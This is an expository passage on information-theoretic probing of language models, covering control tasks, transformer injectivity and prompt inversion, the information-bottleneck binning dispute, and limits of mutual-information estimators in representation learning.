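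*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) tested the effect of the amount of data by training probes on samples ranging from a single example to a whole treebank. With few examples, probes predicted English dependency labels worse with BERT's vectors than with no vectors, because they overfitted the vectors' many dimensions. FastText's vectors did not cause this problem. The paper also disputes the call for harder tasks, arguing that even part-of-speech tagging is hard when examples are scarce.

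But scarce training data cannot be the whole explanation. The part-of-speech curves for Basque and Turkish had almost levelled off by the end of the treebank, with BERT and fastText still roughly equal. Finnish has over fifty times as many training tokens as Marathi, yet its gain is lower.

Ambiguity seems to matter more. The three languages with the most ambiguous words all show positive gains, while five of the six with the least show negative gains or none. Where context adds little information, a slightly larger error in the BERT probe is enough to make the estimate negative. Probably, then, context had little to add in this task and the probes failed to capture some of it, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the shortfall.

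The design also made negative results more likely than necessary. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that the gain is defined as conditional information, yet the procedure trains one probe on R and another on c(R). They propose training a probe on both together.

Before drawing conclusions about a model, a researcher can check whether the task needs context. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports significantly lower scores when language models receive the probed word alone than when they receive the full sentence. The vector for the word alone depends only on that word, so this is also a control function, with the advantage that it comes from the same network.

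Context adds no information about properties that the word itself fixes, such as its spelling, so the true mutual-information gain for them is zero in any model. Yet *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) finds that when a model is asked about a word's characters, a second signal appears late in the network at the position of the answer. In larger models, a linear probe can read more about the characters there than from the word's own tokens. The mutual-information gain would not reflect this signal, because the characters have only become easier for a linear probe to read. The paper recommends reporting how well the characters can be predicted from the word alone before treating such a signal as hidden knowledge.

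### Random labels or reduced vectors

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks replace the real labels with random ones. Control functions keep the real labels and reduce the vectors instead. Pimentel and colleagues prefer control functions because, they argue, random labels remove the ambiguity of real words and selectivity penalizes memorization.

A control task can be easier than the real task it is compared with. In dependency edge prediction, a probe must find the word that each word depends on. Hewitt and Liang built a control task for this by randomly assigning each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A perceptron with one hidden layer scored 93.0% on the control task and 92.3% on real edges, for a selectivity of −0.7 points.

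Hewitt and Liang also draw evidence from probes' errors. Their perceptron often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the treebank labels it singular. The linear probe did so much less often. They suspect that the perceptron combined two separate cues, the final -s and the capitalized name, into a category that ELMo's vectors did not themselves represent. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the perceptron was more accurate overall, so the linear probe must misread the vectors more often. That reply is weak because the accuracies were so close, at 97.3% and 97.2%. The perceptron was better at other distinctions, such as telling adjectives from nouns, and neither pattern of errors shows which probe is more faithful to the network.

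Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the choice hardly matters, because the two controls are equivalent. They measure selectivity in bits, as the loss on random labels minus the loss on real ones, and make three assumptions:

1. The random labels are independent of the vectors.
2. The control function's output is independent of the real labels.
3. Probes with the same settings fit the real task equally well in both experiments.

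Up to a constant, both differences then equal I(Y;R) plus the control probe's divergence minus the real probe's. The two criteria would therefore rank probes nearly the same way.

The derivation is sound, but the original controls do not meet its first two conditions. Hewitt and Liang's random labels depend on the word, and the word can be recovered from the vectors, so the labels and vectors are far from independent. The controls of Pimentel and colleagues deliberately keep the word, which is highly informative about the tag. In the example of "dog", "eat" and "love", perfect probes would give a gain of 0.5 bits but a selectivity of zero bits, because they would also solve the control task without error.

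Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments do not support the claim either. They trained probes on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish with over 10,000 settings and ranked them by both criteria. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single criterion gives correlations just as low (0.06 to 0.18). But that comparison shows that all these rankings are unstable. Belinkov nevertheless repeats the conclusion that the criteria are almost equivalent in both theory and practice.

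Selectivity concerns how easily the probe can learn arbitrary labels from these vectors, while the gain concerns how much the vectors reveal about the tag once the word is known. Selectivity can also conflict with other tests of a probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite.

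Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. One way is to identify another feature a probe could rely on, then randomize the labels so that only this feature predicts them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the layers under study scored higher than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen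 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

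## The argument that every layer contains all the input's information

Pimentel and colleagues base their control functions on the assumption that no two occurrences of a word share a contextual vector. If each vector is unique, it identifies the whole sentence as well as the word, so every layer of the network has exactly as much mutual information with any property as the raw text has.

### From distinct vectors to equal information

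The argument runs as follows:

1. The representation is a deterministic function of the input: R = φ(X).
2. The function φ is injective, so two different inputs never get the same representation.
3. For an injective function, the data-processing inequality becomes an equality.
4. Therefore I(Y;R) = I(Y;X) for every property Y.

The proof is short. Since φ is injective, a function φ⁻¹ leads from each representation back to its input. Applying the inequality to φ and then to φ⁻¹ gives

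$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;\varphi(X)) \ge I(Y;\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(X))) = I(Y;X).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so no term in between can be smaller. This holds for any Y, such as a part of speech or the number of vowels in the sentence. It also holds no matter how hard φ⁻¹ is to compute or how close together the vectors lie.

Pimentel and colleagues draw a corollary about their own measure, the gain over a control that keeps only the word. With perfect probes,

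$$G = I(Y;R) - I(Y;\text{word}) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;\text{word}) = I(Y;X \mid \text{word}).$$

The formula no longer depends on the network φ. It measures how much information a sentence adds about a tag for someone who already knows the word, which is a property of the language. In the corpus of "dog", "eat" and "love", the gain of 0.5 bits reflects the ambiguity of "love". Any network with distinct vectors would have the same gain, whatever it had learned.

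The premise of determinism holds for a network that runs without random components, and the equality for injective functions is a theorem, so only injectivity needs defending. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues defended it with a counting argument. Sentences are countable and real vectors are uncountable, so two sentences would be infinitely unlikely to share a vector. They note that even if every vector were drawn at random from a Gaussian, the chance of drawing the same one twice would be zero.

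But a network does not draw its vectors at random. The counting argument shows only that distinct vectors are possible, not that a given network produces them. FastText, for example, has the same uncountable space available and still gives "love" the same vector in every sentence.

### Why transformers almost never merge two prompts

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves injectivity for decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Injectivity had looked doubtful because several components of these networks are many-to-one on arbitrary vectors. Layer normalization, for example, rescales vectors to a standard size, so it gives nearly the same output for a vector and its double. But a language model never receives arbitrary vectors. A finite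 vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts, and injectivity requires only that no two of them produce the same state at the last position.

The proof fixes two prompts and considers the parameter settings θ at which their final states are equal. It relies on real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products and compositions. The parts of a transformer are too, if it uses a smooth activation function such as tanh or GELU. The squared distance between the two prompts' final states is therefore a real-analytic function of θ.

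Such a function cannot be zero over a whole region unless it is zero everywhere. So either the two prompts collide at every setting, or the colliding settings have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. A single setting that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass that token's vector through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first mismatched token to the last position. Random initialization therefore produces a collision with probability zero, and this holds for all pairs of prompts together because there are finitely many.

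For example, suppose a toy network with one parameter θ maps one prompt to θ² and another to θ + 2. The outputs are equal only when θ² − θ − 2 = 0, which means θ = 2 or θ = −1. If θ is drawn from a Gaussian, it has probability zero of equaling either value.

Nikolaou and colleagues also rule out collisions caused by training, for any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Each step is a real-analytic map from old parameters to new ones, and it is locally invertible outside a set of measure zero. A step therefore cannot map a region of parameter space with positive volume to a set with zero volume.

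The guarantee still allows training to bring two prompts' outputs arbitrarily close together. Suppose the toy network's loss is (θ − 2)²/2, whose minimum lies exactly on a collision. Each step of size 0.1 removes a tenth of the remaining distance to θ = 2, so after 100 steps from θ = 3, the two outputs are about 0.00008 apart. Because they still differ, the mutual information has not fallen, but a decoder would now need very precise readings to tell the prompts apart.

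*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to each layer separately and to other smooth optimizers such as Adam. It also lists what the idealization leaves out. The theorem does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, though both are common, or the activation function ReLU, which is zero for every negative input and therefore not analytic. On a real computer, parameters can take only finitely many values, so arguments about measure zero do not strictly apply. The theorem also does not cover BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, so injectivity is still an assumption for the network that Pimentel and colleagues probed.

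### Searching for collisions

Because of these gaps, tests on actual models matter. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and a corpus of Python code, and compared the last-position states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

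Unrelated passages are an easy test because they are unlikely to end in the same state. For a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the results. They again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. That figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary yields over 34 billion pairs per prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens yields about 1.3 billion pairs per prompt, so its test was probably much smaller.

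Nikolaou and colleagues also tested quantized models, which store their weights at reduced precision. With 8-bit integers (INT8) or 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4), three models still produced no collisions. They report that quantization more than doubled the smallest distance between states, but their figures for FP4 show a rise of only 79% for Llama and 54% for Mistral. Rounding the weights is a mild test of injectivity, since it produces a slightly different network whose states can still take very finely spaced values.

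Von Strauss rounded the states themselves. With 8 bits per coordinate, no two states coincided in any of the Llama and Qwen models he tested. With 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers. Each state has 4,096 coordinates with 16 possible values apiece, so 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ vectors are possible, far more than the 100,000 texts he started from. One probable cause of the collisions is that he used a single rounding scale for each layer, set by its most extreme value, so ordinary differences were rounded away. The collisions illustrate why counting the possible vectors is not enough to show that states stay distinct.

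A few collisions would do little harm to the conclusion about information, though. When R is a function of X, the loss of information is

$$I(Y;X) - I(Y;R) = I(Y;X \mid R) \le H(X \mid R).$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the input that remains after seeing the representation. Suppose 0.1% of inputs share their representation with exactly one other, equally likely input. Each of these inputs leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the average is 0.001 bits, and the representation can't lose more than that about any property of the input. Treating all layers as equally informative is therefore a good approximation even for a network that is not quite injective.

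### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also present an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs the prompt exactly from the states at all positions of one layer, given the model's weights. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that state. It then keeps the first token fixed and finds the second in the same way, continuing to the end of the prompt. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials, and using gradients to choose candidates usually finds the right one much sooner.

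On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Ten of the prompts were random token strings, so the method does not depend on guessing plausible English. Trying candidates in random order also succeeded but took over an hour per prompt. On FP4 versions of Mistral and Llama, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

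*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) builds on the theorem with a practical method that searches for each token's vector in continuous space and chooses an actual token only at the end. At its standard settings, the method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. Doubling the number of optimization steps and testing up to 10,000 candidates per position instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. The failures were mostly common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours. SIPIT's published code reached 100% on the same kind of prompt and ran at least 27 times faster. The states contained the same information in all of these trials, and only the search differed.

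SIPIT cannot recover the prompt from the last position's state alone. That state determines the whole prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient recovery method to future work.

### Where a probe sees less than the whole input

Most of the probes in the linguistic experiments read one word's vector, not the full set of states in a layer. In a decoder-only model, that vector depends only on the word itself and the words before it. GPT-2's state at "love" is therefore the same in "love is blind" as in "love your neighbour", and no probe can recover from it whether the word is a noun or a verb. For a word at position t, the argument gives I(Y;Rₜ) = I(Y;X₁…Xₜ), which can be well below the information about Y in the full sentence.

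The data-processing inequality applies to whole layers, not to single positions. A word's initial vector identifies only the word and perhaps its position. Attention then adds information from earlier words, so the information at one position can grow with depth. But nearly all the growth in mutual information happens in the first attention layer, because after that layer the state at that position almost surely identifies the entire prefix.

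Pooling can also lose information. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues pooled much less, averaging BERT's vectors only over the pieces of each word, and averages of contextual vectors may still differ between inputs. But a proof that the individual vectors are distinct does not show that their averages are.

When noise is added, R is no longer a function of X. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, studied whether adding Gaussian noise to a model's states can hide the prompt. An inversion method that exactly recovered 94% of GPT-2 prefixes from clean states recovered none under one of the noise schemes. But the noise that protected prompts also made the model's predictions worse. None of the 1,536 noise settings gave even moderate privacy against an attacker who knew the noise distribution while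 keeping the model moderately useful. For clean states, mutual information depends only on whether the states differ, but the amount of information that survives a given amount of noise depends on how far apart they are.

### Information that seemed to change during training

This difference was central to an older dispute about deep learning, which concerned I(X;R), the information that a layer has about the input. If X is discrete and φ is injective, I(X;R) equals H(X) at every layer and every stage of training. If X is continuous, I(X;R) is infinite in a deterministic network, according to the survey *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020). Yet proponents of the information bottleneck theory of deep learning reported that I(X;R) falls during training, after an initial phase of fitting the data. They called this fall compression and argued that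 it causes networks to generalize, or perform well on new data.

The fall came from the way they estimated the quantity. To get a finite number, they divided each unit's range of activity into intervals, or bins, and treated all values in a bin as equal. The binned value is no longer an injective function of the input. Take four equally likely inputs and a unit that computes tanh(wx), with four bins of width 0.5 between −1 and 1:

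| Input x | Output at w = 0.5 | Bin | Output at w = 3 | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.762 | 1 | −0.99999 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.462 | 2 | −0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 3 | 0.995 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 4 | 0.99999 | 4 |

If training increases w from 0.5 to 3, the binned estimate falls from 2 bits to 1. The true mutual information stays at 2 bits because the four outputs are still different, and bins of width 0.001 would separate them again. A linear unit shows no compression here, because a larger weight only moves its outputs further apart.

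In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe and colleagues (2018) found through analysis and simulation that whether compression appeared depended mainly on the activation function. It appeared with functions such as tanh, which flatten out at both ends, as the units' activity moved into the flat regions. It did not appear with linear functions or functions that flatten out at only one end. In the journal version, Saxe and colleagues (2019) attribute the general claims about compression to the assumptions researchers made to obtain a finite mutual information in a deterministic network.

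A reply, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), objects that fixed bins underestimate compression in units whose activity has no upper limit. With bins fitted to each layer's activity, its estimates show compression in ReLU networks too. This may well be a fairer way to compare networks, but it also implies that the result depends strongly on the estimation procedure, whereas the actual mutual information of a deterministic layer does not depend on the choice of bins. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which reviews the dispute, also cites findings that bin size strongly influences the estimates.

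Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made the question well posed by studying networks with noise in their internal representations, where I(X;R) is finite and can change. They traced its fall during training to clustering. As the representations of inputs from the same class move closer together, the noise makes it harder to tell which input produced a given representation. They also identified the binned estimate as a measure of clustering, so the original experiments had detected clustering but mislabeled it.

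Clustering may not explain generalization either. The 2020 survey describes networks that generalized better when training suppressed tight clusters. It also reports that, in the noisy setting, the number of samples any good estimator needs grows exponentially with the layer's dimension. That would make the approach impractical for language models, whose states have thousands of dimensions.

Binning and added noise both limit the resolution at which a network's activity is measured, so the resulting information estimates depend on that resolution as well as on the network. The exception is a network that itself rounds its activity to the same bins, for which the binned estimate is the true value. Claims that information about the input shrinks from layer to layer need the same scrutiny as claims that it shrinks during training.

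### Untrained networks and arbitrary codes

The injectivity theorem holds before training begins. The states of a transformer with random weights therefore have as much mutual information with parts of speech as those of the same transformer after training on billions of words. Training may not move the states further apart either. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and tracked the distance between the states of its most similar prompts, relative to the average length of its vectors. This ratio stayed near its initial value of about 0.2 throughout training.

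Injectivity does not require a network. Suppose someone lists every sentence up to some maximum length, with every choice of marked word, shuffles the list and represents each entry by its position. Each input then has its own integer, which contains all of the input's information about every property. For English part-of-speech tags, that is at least the 3.38 bits that Pimentel and colleagues estimated from BERT, since BERT's vectors cannot contain more information about the tags than the text does. But because the order is random, a probe trained on a sample of these integers could do no better on new ones than predict the overall tag frequencies, and its lower bound on the mutual information would be about zero. The same problem arises with encrypted text, and V-information resolves it by limiting the decoder.

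Zhu and Rudzicz's splitting of a probe's loss into entropy, mutual information and KL divergence shows where the difference between the integer and the vector has gone. If two layers R₁ and R₂ are both injective, their mutual information with Y is the same, and it cancels:

$$H_q(Y \mid R_1) - H_q(Y \mid R_2) = \mathrm{KL}_1 - \mathrm{KL}_2.$$

Apart from sampling error, the difference between the two layers' results then comes entirely from how well the probes approximated the truth. A curve of probe loss across a language model's layers does not show where Shannon information is located, because a probe with no limits would have the same loss at every layer.

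This argument poses a problem for the advice to use the strongest probe. In principle, the strongest probe for a layer would run an inversion method such as SIPIT on the layer's states and pass the recovered text to the best available tagger. This probe would give every layer the same score, whether or not the network was trained, and the score would reflect the tagger's performance. Someone who wanted only the mutual information could skip the network and evaluate the tagger on the input text.

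### Opposite conclusions from the same theorem

Pimentel and colleagues write that if probing means estimating mutual information, the search for syntax in contextual vectors is "nonsensical", because the answer is known before the experiment starts. They don't recommend giving up probes, but conclude that research should turn to ease of extraction, which they leave to others to define.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation, because a probe that fails on a model's states cannot have failed for lack of information. This is correct for a probe with access to the states that determine the input, and it is a useful warning against treating a failed probe as proof that information is absent. Injectivity offers much less support for interpreting successful probes, because it also holds for an untrained network and so cannot support a claim about what a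 particular model has learned to represent.

Both views leave open whether mutual information is the right thing to measure. The theorem makes probing uninformative only if we assume that it is. Probes give different results for different layers, as they did in Alain and Bengio's image classifier, so the representations differ in some way that mutual information doesn't measure. It seems more reasonable to give up mutual information as the target than to dismiss these results. The results then depend on the probe and its training data, so researchers have to justify those choices.

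*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) discusses a recent experiment that tested whether a language model's internal states represent the route the model did not choose in small symbolic worlds. Sion starts from the premise that a deterministic model's states add no information to the full prompt, and so asks how the model organizes and uses what the prompt contains. A probe on the states answered correctly for 2.0% of 293 matched pairs of worlds, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion does not infer from this that the model lacks a representation of the other route.

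## Why maximizing mutual information does not explain good representations

*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) tested whether maximizing mutual information explains why some encoders learn good representations, and found that it mostly does not. Around 2018 and 2019, several of the most successful methods for training image encoders without labels had maximizing mutual information as their stated goal, and their success looked like evidence for this explanation. But if an encoder never gives two inputs the same vector, further training cannot raise the mutual information between its output and any property of the input.

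### From InfoMax to two views

The idea goes back to the InfoMax principle, which Ralph Linsker proposed in 1988. The principle is to choose the representation R = φ(X) that has the most mutual information with the input X, possibly subject to constraints on φ. Without constraints, a copy of the input is an optimal solution.

*Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization* (Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues, 2018) revived the principle in a method called Deep InfoMax. The method trains an encoder together with a second network that classifies pairs as matching or mismatched. A matching pair combines the encoder's vector for an image with a grid of features from an earlier layer for the same image, while a mismatched pair takes the grid from another image. The estimate of mutual information rises as the second network classifies the pairs more reliably, and training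 adjusts both networks to increase that estimate.

Hjelm and colleagues found that maximizing information about the whole image was often not enough for classification. An encoder with limited capacity can use that capacity to encode pixel noise. They therefore maximized the average mutual information between the encoder's output vector and each local patch. With 64 patches, one bit of noise confined to a single patch adds only 1/64 of a bit to this average, while a one-bit feature visible in every patch adds a full bit. Under the whole-image objective, each would add one bit. The local version greatly improved classification, while the whole-image version was more useful for reconstructing the image.

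Most of the related methods compare two views of one image, such as its top and bottom halves, two random crops, or different colour channels. Call the views X₁ and X₂, and their representations R = φ(X₁) and R′ = φ′(X₂). Training raises an estimate of I(R;R′). Both representations come from the same image X, so the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(R;R') \le I(X;R) \le I(X;R,R').$$

Increasing the information the two vectors share therefore raises a lower bound on the quantity in Linsker's principle. This shared information is also easier to work with, because both vectors are usually much smaller than the image.

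### The InfoNCE bound

The usual training loss comes from InfoNCE, a bound that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018. Take K images and compute both vectors for each. A function f, called the critic, scores every combination of a first vector and a second vector:

$$I(R;R') \ge I_{\mathrm{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log_2\frac{e^{f(r_i,\,r'_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(r_i,\,r'_j)}}\right].$$

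The fraction is K times the probability that a softmax over the scores assigns to the right partner. The bound is therefore log₂ K minus the cross-entropy of a classifier that picks each vector's partner from K candidates. It has the same form as a probe's bound, H(Y) − H_q(Y | R), with the partner's position as the label. If there are four candidates and the classifier always assigns probability 0.97 to the right one, the bound is 2 − 0.04 = 1.96 bits.

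Since cross-entropy is never negative, InfoNCE can't exceed log₂ K bits. With K = 128 images, the limit is 7 bits (4.85 nats), even if the two views share 50 bits of information.

Tschannen and colleagues also used a second bound, NWJ (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), which has no ceiling but is much noisier. In nats,

$$I(R;R') \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(r,r')}\left[f(r,r')\right] - e^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(r)p(r')}\left[e^{f(r,r')}\right].$$

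The first average runs over matching pairs and the second over independently drawn ones.

### Encoders that cannot change the information

Tschannen and colleagues split the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into top and bottom halves of 392 pixels each. They trained an encoder for each half to raise one of the two bounds, using no labels and batches of 128 images. Then they froze the encoder for the top half and measured how accurately a linear probe could identify the digit from its output. For comparison, a linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half scored about 85%, and small networks trained with labels scored about 94%.

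In one experiment, the encoders were invertible by construction. Each of their 30 layers shifted some coordinates by an amount that depended only on the others, so subtracting that amount reversed the shift. I(R;R′) therefore equaled I(X₁;X₂) for any weights. Both bounds still rose during training, and the linear classifier became more accurate on the representations than on raw pixels.

Mutual information did not increase, so it cannot explain this improvement. Each bound rose only because it came closer to the fixed true value. The critic in this experiment was bilinear, f(r, r′) = rᵀWr′, so it was linear in each vector. Training seems to have rearranged the information into a form that such a critic could use and that also suited a linear classifier.

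Tschannen and colleagues then used the same architecture to make representations worse. They trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the encoder's output, while training the encoder to make the classifier assign equal probabilities to all ten digits. At first, the encoder's output was close to a copy of the pixels, and classification accuracy was similar to that on raw pixels. As training continued, a separate classifier did worse on the encoder's output than on raw pixels, although the encoder was still invertible and so still maximized mutual information. They show a single run, which is enough to establish that such encoders exist. Maximal mutual information therefore does not guarantee a good representation. They expect that a lossless image format such as PNG would also be a poor representation, despite preserving all the information in the image.

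Tschannen and colleagues also tested an encoder that was free to discard information. They used a network that could be invertible or not, and started it close to a plain copy of its input. They added the same random noise vector to both halves of each picture, with a standard deviation of 0.05 against 0.3 for the pixels. Because the halves shared the noise, an encoder that removed it would lose mutual information. During training both the bounds and the accuracy rose, but the encoder became steadily harder to invert, as measured by its condition number, which compares how far the encoder stretches small changes in different directions. They infer that the bounds favour encoders that suppress much of the noise over encoders that preserve it. This is weaker evidence than the other two results, because a large condition number makes inversion numerically difficult but not impossible, so the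 true mutual information may not have fallen.

### Simple critics and different architectures

The critic determines how tight the bound can be, just as the probe does in probing. Tschannen and colleagues compared a bilinear critic with two larger ones of about 40,000 parameters each. One passed each vector through its own small network and took the inner product of the results. The other fed both vectors into a single multi-layer perceptron. The encoders were the same in all three cases and produced 100-dimensional vectors.

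The linear classifier barely beat the raw-pixel baseline with the perceptron critic, but clearly beat it with the other two critics under both bounds. Yet the perceptron critic gave the highest value of NWJ, and the bilinear critic gave the lowest value and the best representation. The InfoNCE values are of little use for comparing tightness here, because all three critics came close to that bound's ceiling. The NWJ results show that a tighter bound on mutual information can go with a worse representation.

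A likely reason is that a flexible critic can recognize matching pairs however the vectors arrange their information, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to make that information easy to extract. A simple critic puts more pressure on the encoder to do so. Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the strongest probe on a frozen representation, which the experiment does not contradict. But the experiment suggests that the tightness of a bound has little to do with what makes a representation useful.

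In the last comparison, Tschannen and colleagues trained two kinds of encoder to reach the same value of the bound, either 2 or 4 nats (2.9 or 5.8 bits), instead of maximizing it. One was a perceptron with 238,000 parameters, and the other was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, with 220,000. Both reached the targets, but the convolutional encoder gave clearly better accuracy. Both networks reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels, so the perceptron was not simply worse at recognizing digits.

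This shows that the value of the bound is not a sufficient measure of quality. It does not show that encoders with equal mutual information differed in quality, because each bound may fall below the true mutual information by a different amount. The experiments with invertible encoders give better evidence about mutual information itself, but they used only MNIST. The comparisons of critics and architectures gave similar results on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. A linear classifier on the pixels of the top half of each CIFAR10 image scores only about 24%.

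One could object that the results depend on using a linear classifier, since a classifier strong enough to invert the encoders would perform equally well with all of them. Tschannen and colleagues reply that a highly nonlinear evaluation would defeat the purpose of learning representations that transfer efficiently to new tasks. This seems right, but it means that in their experiments a good representation is one that a limited decoder can use well.

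### Metric learning as an explanation

Tschannen and colleagues suggest that these methods work because they are a form of metric learning, in which a network learns to place similar items close together. A training example has an anchor, a positive item that should lie near it and a negative item that should lie farther away. InfoNCE can take the same form:

$$I_{\mathrm{NCE}} = \log_2 K - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log_2\left(1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{f(r_i,\,r'_j) - f(r_i,\,r'_i)}\right)\right].$$

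The second term depends only on the differences between the right partner's score and the wrong partners' scores. With two candidates, it is 1 bit when both score equally and 0.07 bits when the right partner scores 3 higher. If both views share an encoder and the critic is an inner product, this term is a loss that Sohn proposed for metric learning in 2016.

This account makes sense of the simple critics, because an inner product is a natural measure of closeness even though it gives a weak bound on mutual information. The account also explains why researchers have found the choice of negatives so important, even when that choice breaks the connection with mutual information.

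InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information only when the K pairs in a batch are independent. Tschannen and colleagues tested pairs of correlated numbers that include a random shift, which is the same for every pair in a batch but varies between batches. The two numbers have a correlation of 0.2 over all batches, which corresponds to 0.03 bits of mutual information. Within a batch, the correlation is 0.9, which corresponds to 1.2 bits. Both InfoNCE and NWJ gave estimates above the true value.

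Researchers often break the independence condition on purpose. Van den Oord and colleagues learned representations of speech from many speakers and found that taking negatives from the same speaker as the anchor was more effective, although a valid bound would need negatives from the whole mixture of speakers. Metric learning offers an obvious explanation. When every candidate has the same voice, the network has to use something other than the voice to tell them apart.

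Metric learning is a plausible explanation, but the experiments do not test it against alternatives. The exact equivalence with a metric-learning loss also holds only for InfoNCE, but experiments with NWJ found much the same pattern across encoders and critics.

### Why large amounts of information are hard to measure

Mutual information is also hard to measure. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that the variance of some estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information.

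Two variables that are always equal and have 1,024 equally likely values share 10 bits of mutual information. With the best possible critic, the NWJ bound requires the average of a ratio over independently drawn pairs. The ratio is 1,024 when the two values match and zero otherwise, so its true average is 1. But a batch of 128 independent pairs contains no match 88% of the time, which makes the sample average zero and the estimate of mutual information 11.4 bits. A single match raises the sample average to 8 and lowers the estimate to −0.1 bits. The estimates average 10 bits over many batches, but no single estimate is near 10.

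In general, Song and Ermon prove that the variance of the NWJ estimate with the best critic is at least

$$\frac{e^{I} - 1}{n},$$

where I is the true mutual information in nats and n is the number of independently drawn pairs. Keeping the variance steady therefore takes exponentially more samples as I grows. The same limit holds for large samples in MINE, a popular neural estimator. Song and Ermon reduce the variance by capping extreme ratios, at the price of some bias.

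An estimator with a constant percentage error could still rank encoders correctly, so Song and Ermon also tested whether estimates behave like mutual information. An estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise when the variables are processed, and should double for two independent copies of the same pair. None of the existing estimators they considered passed all these tests on images. Estimators that score pairs with a critic did badly on the doubling test when the mutual information was high. InfoNCE must fail it near its ceiling, because the estimate has no room to double.

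McAllester and Stratos prove that a better estimator cannot remove the problem. Suppose a method takes N pairs and returns a lower bound on the mutual information that, for every possible distribution, is correct with probability 0.99. If N is at least 50, that bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability 0.96, however large the true value is. For a million pairs, this limit is about 47 bits.

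The proof relies on the fact that N draws from a distribution with an enormous number of rare items will hardly ever include the same rare item twice. The same is true of a distribution with only a fixed multiple of N² rare items, so samples from the two distributions look alike. The smaller distribution has an entropy of only about 2 log N, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A method that is reliable for every distribution must therefore give an answer low enough for the smaller one, even when the sample comes from the larger one. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) derives a related limit of log N and proposes replacing the KL divergence in mutual information with a distance that is sensitive to geometry.

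McAllester and Stratos also compared estimators on Gaussian vectors, where the true mutual information can be calculated. Each estimator received 128 pairs per training step. The table shows their results, converted to bits.

| True value | InfoNCE | NWJ | Difference of cross-entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 72.8 | 150.3 |

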